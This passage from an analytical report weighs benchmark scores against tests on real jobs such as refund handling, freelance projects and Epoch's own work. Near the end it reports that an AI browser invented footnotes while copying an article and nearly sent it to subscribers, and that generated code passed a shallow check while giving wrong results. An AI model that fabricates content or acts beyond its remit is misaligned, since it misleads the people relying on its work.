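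Finnveden agreed that accuracy above 99.99% is very hard to reach and that a self-driving car needs it, but he thought most of the work on his list did not. He estimated that with an error rate of 0.1% to 1%, somebody who orders something cheap every day would get the wrong thing about once a year. People can read important emails before an assistant sends them and test routine code. They already use search results, translations and spell checkers that are wrong more than 1% of the time. He accepted that the last 0.01% could matter where a model is closely tied to other software.

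Both positions can be right, depending on the cost of an error and the cost of checking for one. Suppose the representative's three minutes per request cost $1, and a wrong decision costs the shop the price of the goods. Checking the model's decision takes her 30 seconds, or 17 cents, and when she finds a mistake she handles the request herself. For simplicity, suppose she finds every mistake and the model is free to use. The table shows the average cost per request.

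| Model's error rate | Unchecked, $40 kettle | Unchecked, $500 coffee machine | With a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.04 | $0.50 | $0.17 |
| 1% | $0.40 | $5.00 | $0.18 |
| 5% | $2.00 | $25.00 | $0.22 |

For kettles, Finnveden's range is good enough even without a check, because every figure in it is below the $1 that the representative costs. For coffee machines, an unchecked model saves money at a 0.1% error rate, but at 1% it costs five times as much as the representative. With a quick check, the error rate hardly matters. But if the representative has to reread the whole conversation and look up the order again, checking takes as long as doing the work, and the model saves nothing.

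The researcher's two objections fit into the same calculation. A wrong refund costs more than $40 if it also triggers a claim against the courier and an order for a replacement kettle, or if the shop has to explain the mistake to a regulator. Where a law or company policy reserves a decision for a person, though, no error rate is low enough to automate it. The error rate can also change once customers are involved. If a fraudster discovers a message that always gets a refund, a mistake that used to affect one request in 1,000 could affect hundreds.

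A real checker will miss some mistakes. The consultants who worked with GPT-4 often failed to notice when it had misled them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theory in which a check can even make decisions worse, because people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know when both may rest on the same information. A representative might feel doubly sure that the kettle arrived cracked because the model's answer matches her own view, although both are based only on the customer's message. In this theory, once the AI is capable enough, it does better alone than with a person who makes this error. Training people to recognise the overlap raises the level of capability at which that happens, so human checks stay useful for longer.

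### Economic models of linked tasks

Unlike exposure scores, some economic models don't let a strong task make up for a weak one. An O-ring model multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together to get the quality of the product. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on these models, illustrates this with a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named his theory after the O-ring seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

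*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also accounts for the worker's time. Her time is fixed, so when a machine takes over some tasks, she can spend longer on the rest. This can improve the product even if the machine is worse than she was at every task it takes over. As an invented example, suppose she has an hour for five tasks. At 12 minutes each, she does every task with a quality of 0.80, so the product's quality is 0.80⁵, or 0.33. A machine then takes over three tasks and does each with a quality of 0.75. She now has 30 minutes for each of the other two, which raises their quality to 0.95 and the product's quality to 0.75³ × 0.95², or 0.38.

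Comparing worker and machine one task at a time is therefore not enough to decide what to automate. Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when machines improve gradually. And workers can earn more when machines do part of their job, because better results on the automated tasks make the remaining ones more valuable. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace.

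*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* deals with the order of the steps and the cost of checking. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. If the AI succeeds with probability q and the person spends time c on each attempt, including the check, the step takes c/q on average, because the AI has to try again until it succeeds. AI can also do several steps in a row with one check at the end. Such a chain takes

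time = c(last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

The paper gives an example with three steps, which the table shows with the times in minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with check | AI success rate | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does the first two and AI does the third, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three with one check at the end, the work takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The firm should therefore give AI the second step even though AI fails at it 70% of the time, because giving that step to a person would lose the time saved on the first.

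This example needs a very good checker. The chain succeeds on only 26% of attempts, so the person checking sees about three wrong results for every right one. If she accepts one in ten of the wrong results, 22% of the results she accepts will be wrong. The firm also has to be able to discard failed attempts. It can discard a draft but not a payment, so the shop should have the representative approve the refund before the money leaves the account.

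The order of the steps can matter as much as their number. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, AI isn't worth using and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps come one after the other, AI does both with a single check, and the work takes 24.2 minutes. A score based on a list of subtasks without their order, such as the one in O\*NET, would be the same for both workflows.

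Better AI also brings uneven gains in this model. For a while, improvements only make the existing arrangement slightly faster. Once the AI is reliable enough to handle a longer chain of steps, the firm reorganises the work and saves much more from each further improvement.

The researchers compared these predictions with data on which tasks people give to Claude. Steps done by AI tended to come next to one another, and among similar steps, those whose neighbours went to AI were more likely to go to AI themselves. AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it were scattered. One weakness is that a language model put the O\*NET tasks in order, but the patterns also appeared in business processes that practitioners had written down in sequence. The patterns fit the theory but don't prove that saved checks are the cause, since neighbouring steps may go to AI together for another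 reason, such as using the same software.

A task that limits everything else is often called a weak link. If a model instantly does the steps that used to take 80% of the representative's time, she can handle five times as many requests, but making the model faster won't raise that number because the remaining steps still take her just as long. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds that the last part of the work is also slow to automate across the economy as a whole. Even in versions of the paper's model where AI eventually does everything, the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly.

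### Most of the subtasks, or most of the requests?

The shop's 10,000 refund requests a year take the representative 500 hours. Suppose a model takes over four of the five subtasks and leaves her to choose what should happen next. To choose, she still has to read each message and look at the order, which takes a minute and a half. Automating 80% of the subtasks therefore only halves her hours, to 250, and every customer still has to wait for her.

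Suppose instead that the model does all five subtasks on the 80% of requests that are clear, and the representative handles the other 2,000 from start to finish. Those are harder than average and take five minutes each, or 167 hours in total. If the model gets 2% of the clear requests wrong and each takes ten minutes to fix, the total rises to 193 hours. The saving is bigger, and most customers get an answer at once. But this arrangement needs a reliable way to tell the clear requests from the rest, which is part of the choosing subtask, so it won't work with a model that can do only the other four.

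Neither arrangement would eliminate the job at a retailer with 100 times as many requests. Its refunds now take about 28 full-time employees, if each works 1,800 hours a year. The first arrangement would leave work for 14 of them, and the second for 11. If quicker service led customers to make twice as many requests, the retailer would need all 28 again under the first arrangement.

The job disappears when the remaining work is small enough to give to somebody else. If the small shop's model could handle 98% of requests alone, the remaining 200 would take 17 hours a year. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* points out that handing work over also takes time, because the next person has to learn what has already happened. Even if that added ten minutes per request, the manager could handle all 200 in 50 hours, and the shop would no longer need a representative for refunds.

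## How do the method's verdicts compare with tests on real work?

In 2020 Finnveden expected that engineers could quite easily adapt a system with near-optimal scores on a set of benchmarks to customer service, personal assistance and routine code. Models have since come close to such scores on many of those benchmarks, so we can now compare his verdict with what happened. Researchers have also begun to give models assignments from many occupations and grade the results. This tests whether a model can do the work, without comparing the work's difficulty with anything else.

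### When did models solve the benchmarks?

Finnveden revisited his curves twice. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to curves he had fitted only to the GPT-3 models. PaLM's average score was on the curve. It did better than the curve on SuperGLUE, about as expected on common sense and reading, and worse on Winograd, question answering and finishing passages.

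He didn't rely much on the average, because it depends on how one weights the benchmarks. Two years of better training methods should also have put PaLM above the curve. He expected newer and harder benchmarks to be more informative, since models have little room to improve on a test they have almost solved.

He added GPT-4 a year later, when OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions, worse on Winogrande and on a reading test with arithmetic, and as expected on HellaSwag. It scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, about the same as people, but 87.5% on Winogrande, below the human score.

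The condition in his verdict therefore has no exact date. By 2023, models had solved some of the benchmarks with few-shot prompting and nearly solved others, but developers were already moving on to harder tests. If near-optimal scores were enough, engineers should have been able to automate the work on his list from about 2023.

### What happened to the work on the list?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an assistant that suggested replies, using a GPT model, before ChatGPT existed. Agents who had the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. This fits Finnveden's remark that engineers could make models useful for such work long before few-shot scores were high.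 But the agents still handled every conversation, so the study doesn't show that a model could have done so alone.

A 2024 benchmark called τ-bench comes closer to testing that. Yao and colleagues had a language model play a customer of an online shop or an airline. The model being tested reads the company's policy, then looks up and changes orders by calling functions. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the shop tasks, it had a less than 25% chance of completing the same task eight times in a row. In 2025 Anthropic reported scores above 80% on the shop tasks for its Claude 4 models.

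GPT-4o was about as good as GPT-4 on language tests, so a model could come close to solving the benchmarks of 2020 and still fail at half of these requests. This counts against Finnveden's "quite easily", although he assumed a company would finetune the model for this work, and nobody had done that with GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed mostly at using the company's systems correctly over a whole conversation, which none of his benchmarks tested.

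Companies' own reports are harder to interpret. The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, which it called the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on costs had lowered quality, and the company began hiring customer-service staff again. Both statements can be true if the assistant handled simple requests well but too few people were left to help the other customers. Klarna also had a commercial interest in looking advanced.

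In 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of customer service representatives would decline slowly, by about 5% between 2023 and 2033.

The verdict on routine code has held up better. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) write that programmers now delegate more work to coding agents and write less code themselves. Finnveden had based this verdict on code that GPT-3 had already written, a small direct trial rather than a benchmark.

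### Could the work be done, or did companies adopt AI?

The number of representatives still employed is only weak, indirect evidence for or against Finnveden's verdicts about what models can do. A shop may keep its representative because connecting a model to its order system costs too much. Another may replace its representative with a model that does the job badly.

Online freelancing should show AI adoption early because clients can stop buying a service without firing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly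 rate became more useful. Clients who still hired a freelancer seem to have cared less about which one they hired.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also finds that demand is shifting, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. OpenAI sells AI models and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so both have a commercial interest in the findings. Still, the two studies together suggest that clients changed what they bought more than they stopped buying.

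Few occupations use AI for most of their tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched 789,768 work-related ChatGPT conversations to O\*NET's tasks. AI use covered at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, compared with an estimated 4% in an earlier study of Claude. The conversations came from people given free access to ChatGPT, many of whom used older models, so current use is probably broader.

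Other causes can also hide the effect of AI or be mistaken for it. The Netherlands had 62,000 fewer self-employed workers than a year earlier, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article. The main reason was stricter enforcement against employers who present their staff as self-employed.

### Tests built from job tasks

Four projects avoid the problem of adoption by giving models work and grading what they produce. *GDPval* uses assignments written by professionals. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded models on tasks from O\*NET. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used whole projects that freelancers had completed. Somerstep and colleagues' index also includes a capability test, for which a language model writes the assignments.

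| Test | Sample | Graders | Human baseline | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Experts in the same occupation | An expert's version of the same work | 74% as good or better, February 2026 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 6,648 O\*NET tasks that involve text | People with experience of the job | None, but graders judge what a manager would accept | About 70% usable without edits, for leading models of late 2025 |
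| Mazeika and colleagues | 240 freelance projects | Trained evaluators, three per project | The freelancer's own work | 41.3% as good or better, November 2026 |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Almost 5,000 scenarios in nine occupations | A language model | None | About 60% of required tool calls correct, for one model |

OpenAI's GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. In one task, a service representative at a government agency has to answer an email about a retirement savings plan. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

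Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and spend more than an hour on each comparison. The blinding isn't perfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two experts agree 71% of the time, which shows that judgments of this kind of work are partly a matter of opinion.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in the original study, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the expert's or better. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score 57% with that share of ties, rather than 50%.

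The score also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A slightly stiff reply and one that promises money the shop doesn't owe can both lose to the expert's version, but the second is a far more serious failure for the shop's owner.

*GDPval* supplies the full context of each task in the prompt, and models did worse when the researchers left some of it out. The test doesn't cover work that requires conversation, proprietary software or personal information, all of which the refund request needs.

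**Tasks graded by experienced workers.** Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cover far more kinds of work. They had GPT-4 select the O\*NET tasks for which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. For each of 6,648 tasks, they wrote up to two concrete assignments, and five of 41 models did each assignment. People with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the work without edits but consider it barely sufficient, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

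Across all 41 models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These shares apply only to tasks that looked suitable for a language model. "Installation, Maintenance, and Repair" had the highest success rate of any job family, 69%, because the test left out physical repairs.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. For the lowest standard, the fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T),

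where T is the time a person needs, in minutes. This gives a success rate of 71% on a three-minute task and 57% on an eight-hour one. METR's curves, which come mostly from software tasks, fall much more steeply. Mertens and colleagues compare METR's pattern to a crashing wave, which suddenly makes tasks of a certain length possible, and their own to a rising tide, which improves results on short and long tasks together.

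The flat curve means that shortness alone doesn't make a task safe to automate for an owner who wants very few errors. The 71% success rate on three-minute tasks is far below the 99% that Finnveden had in mind. That figure includes small and old models, but even the leading models reached only about 70% on tasks of an hour and a half in late 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, reducing it from 30% to 1% would take 11 to 14 years. They project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 and call this a particularly fast scenario.

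The ratings may exaggerate what is left to improve, because some graders will always want an edit that others consider unnecessary. The estimates also changed as more data came in. In the March 2026 version, Mertens and colleagues described a survey of more than 10,000 tasks but reported preliminary results for just over 3,000. They estimated that leading models of mid-2024 succeeded about half the time on tasks of three to four hours. In the July version, they estimated that the same generation succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Their estimate of the doubling time, which is how long it takes for models to handle tasks twice as long, fell from 3.8 months in March to 2.7 in July. Success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. This makes the doubling time less reliable than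 the success rates.

**Whole freelance projects.** The Remote Labor Index uses work that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients. Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories and removed those that didn't suit the test. They paid freelancers for samples of past work and kept 240 of the initial 550 projects, from 23 of the categories. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, and the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

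A model receives the client's brief and files. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work and whether that work is at least as good as the freelancer's. They agreed on more than 94% of decisions, but almost all the work failed, and two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The best system passed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a pass rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen. The next-best two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at 21.3% and 20.8%, so much of the recent jump comes from a single model.

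Part of the earlier rise may come from better conditions. Brand and Burnham report that models first had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, the models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI system that criticised drafts. But a model released in late 2025 already had much of the extra time and software and scored only about 4%, so better conditions don't explain most of the progress.

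The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing human graders with an AI system. After calibration on older models, the AI grader passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. One reason is that checking such work requires the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would see that the picture didn't match it.

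**Scenarios written by a model.** This finding also calls for caution about the fourth test, which has no human graders. Somerstep and colleagues had the model Kimi-k2.5 write workplace requests based on 130 O\*NET tasks, along with the tool calls needed to complete them. A tool call is an instruction to another program, such as a request to look up a customer. The same model then carried out the requests and also simulated the tools and the user. If it misunderstood a task, the same mistake could appear in the request, the expected tool calls and the solution, and go unnoticed.

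Kimi averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps, but got only about 60% of the tool calls right. For the cracked kettle, this could mean looking up the order, checking the rule and making a refund in the right sequence, but refunding the wrong item. When the researchers removed information from the request, the model most often asked for only part of what it needed. When a simulated user helped, it completed more of the sequence but made more errors in individual calls.

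### Why do separate tasks and whole projects give such different scores?

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap is nearly as large for a single model. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting. At lower settings, it scored no more than 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Scale AI's ranking page for the test, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

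The projects are about four times as long on average, but this can't account for much of the difference in success rates. On Mertens and colleagues' curve, the success rate is only about four percentage points lower for a 29-hour task than for a seven-hour one. Within the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as working time rises. The Center for AI Safety reports that models failed at some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Working time is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for such a mixture of jobs.

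A third benchmark also suggests that length isn't the main reason. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours. The best score in February was 30%, far below the score on GDPval's longer tasks. Mercor had revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and had put the relevant files among duplicates and unfinished work from other projects. An AI grader checks the results against a list of facts, so the scores aren't directly comparable with GDPval's, but the shorter tasks were clearly not easier.

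Errors in separate parts could explain the whole gap, since a project with ten independent parts, each with a 71% chance of success, would pass only 3% of the time. But the failures suggest other causes too. In Scale AI's analysis, 45.6% of failed projects had poor-quality work, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had unusable or wrong files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed between views. Some had more than one fault. Missing parts and inconsistencies fit the idea that whole projects are harder than their parts, but an amateurish drawing would also fail as a separate task.

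The choice of tasks probably matters a great deal. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which produce text and Office files. The Remote Labor Index contains far more design, video, audio and architecture, partly because evaluators have to be able to inspect the results in a web browser. Models were generally weaker at such work, and their tools limited them further, since programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux system they used.

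A model that passes 60% of written projects and 2% of multimedia projects would score 7.8% overall if a tenth of the projects were written, and 54.2% if nine-tenths were. These numbers are invented, but the early successes on the Remote Labor Index included report writing and looking up data, as well as sound effects and logos. To work out how much of the real gap comes from the choice of tasks, researchers would have to grade the same projects both whole and in parts.

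The later results make it less likely that models can do separate tasks but have no way of combining them into a finished project. If that were the case, scores would have stayed near zero, but they rose to 41% in about a year, at least for one model. However, both tests give the model a complete brief at the beginning, so neither includes a client who changes her mind halfway through.

### What do these tests add about the refund?

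None of the four tests includes the cracked kettle. Scale AI says the Remote Labor Index excludes customer service because it requires contact with the client. The index's scores, which were low at first and are higher now, therefore neither refute nor confirm Finnveden's verdict on customer service. The owner has to look for a test that resembles each subtask.

| Subtask | Closest test | What it suggests |
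|---|---|---|
| Understand what the customer wants | GDPval's written replies to enquiries | Probably manageable when the message contains all the facts |
| Find the order and the rule | Somerstep and colleagues' tool calls | The model may know the right step and enter the wrong details |
| Decide whether the rule allows a refund | τ-bench's shop policies | Good results by 2025, but on rules that were already written down |
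| Make the refund in the company's system | τ-bench's changes to orders | Possible through programming functions, with little evidence about clicking through screens |
| Choose what to do next | Somerstep and colleagues' requests with missing information | The model may act before asking for everything it needs |

The evaluator who compared the subtasks with language benchmarks had no grade for making the refund and rated the choosing subtask "harder". The direct tests support that caution, since weak models fail at those two subtasks. The tests give less support to the "about equal" grade for finding the order. That grade relied on a similarity between reading a passage and querying a database, but a model can understand the passage perfectly and still call the wrong function.

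For this shop, τ-bench is the most useful of the tests because it checks the final state of the order rather than how convincing the conversation sounds. A score of 80% still means one request in five goes wrong, and it doesn't show whether those requests are unusual or ordinary.

### One writer tries to automate his own job

A worker can also test a model on tasks from his own job. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, did this in February 2026. He chose three pieces of work that he expected to be fairly difficult for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. He judged each result by whether he would use it.

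The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quickly produced a working site. The site would have passed a test that checked only whether the buttons worked, but its predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing.

The second was to write a newsletter article from survey data. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds, which fixed some problems and created others. No single error made the article useless, but there were so many small ones that he would rather have started again.

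The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack. It takes Ho about two hours and little thought, and it is the kind of routine assistance that Finnveden expected to be easy. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying and pasting the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

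Ho gave even odds that AI would build the website on the first try by late 2027, do the copying by mid-2028 and write the article by late 2028 or early 2029. He found writing the article easier than building the website, but expected AI to take longer to learn to write it, partly because good writing is hard to measure.

Three tasks and one judge are a small sample, and Ho could have got more out of the models with more effort. Epoch has since tested models on a larger set of its own tasks, including graphic design and planning research. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of a list of requirements. That is not the share of tasks they finished, since an article with good graphs and invented footnotes can meet most of the requirements and still be unpublishable. Hong (2026) later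 tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of them, including Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Even if AI had passed all three of his tests, Ho didn't expect to lose his job, because he would spend his time on something else. His example is Epoch's podcast, whose staff prepare questions in advance. If a model wrote better questions than they do, the host's ability to follow up on unexpected answers would then limit the quality of an interview. Nobody would have listed that as the difficult part while preparing questions still took most of the effort. Ho warns that people who equate a job with one task will predict the job's automation too early.

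The same can happen at the shop. Once a model handles the clear refunds, the representative may spend her day with customers who dispute its decisions. That work wasn't among the five subtasks because the model wasn't yet deciding refunds when the evaluator wrote the list.
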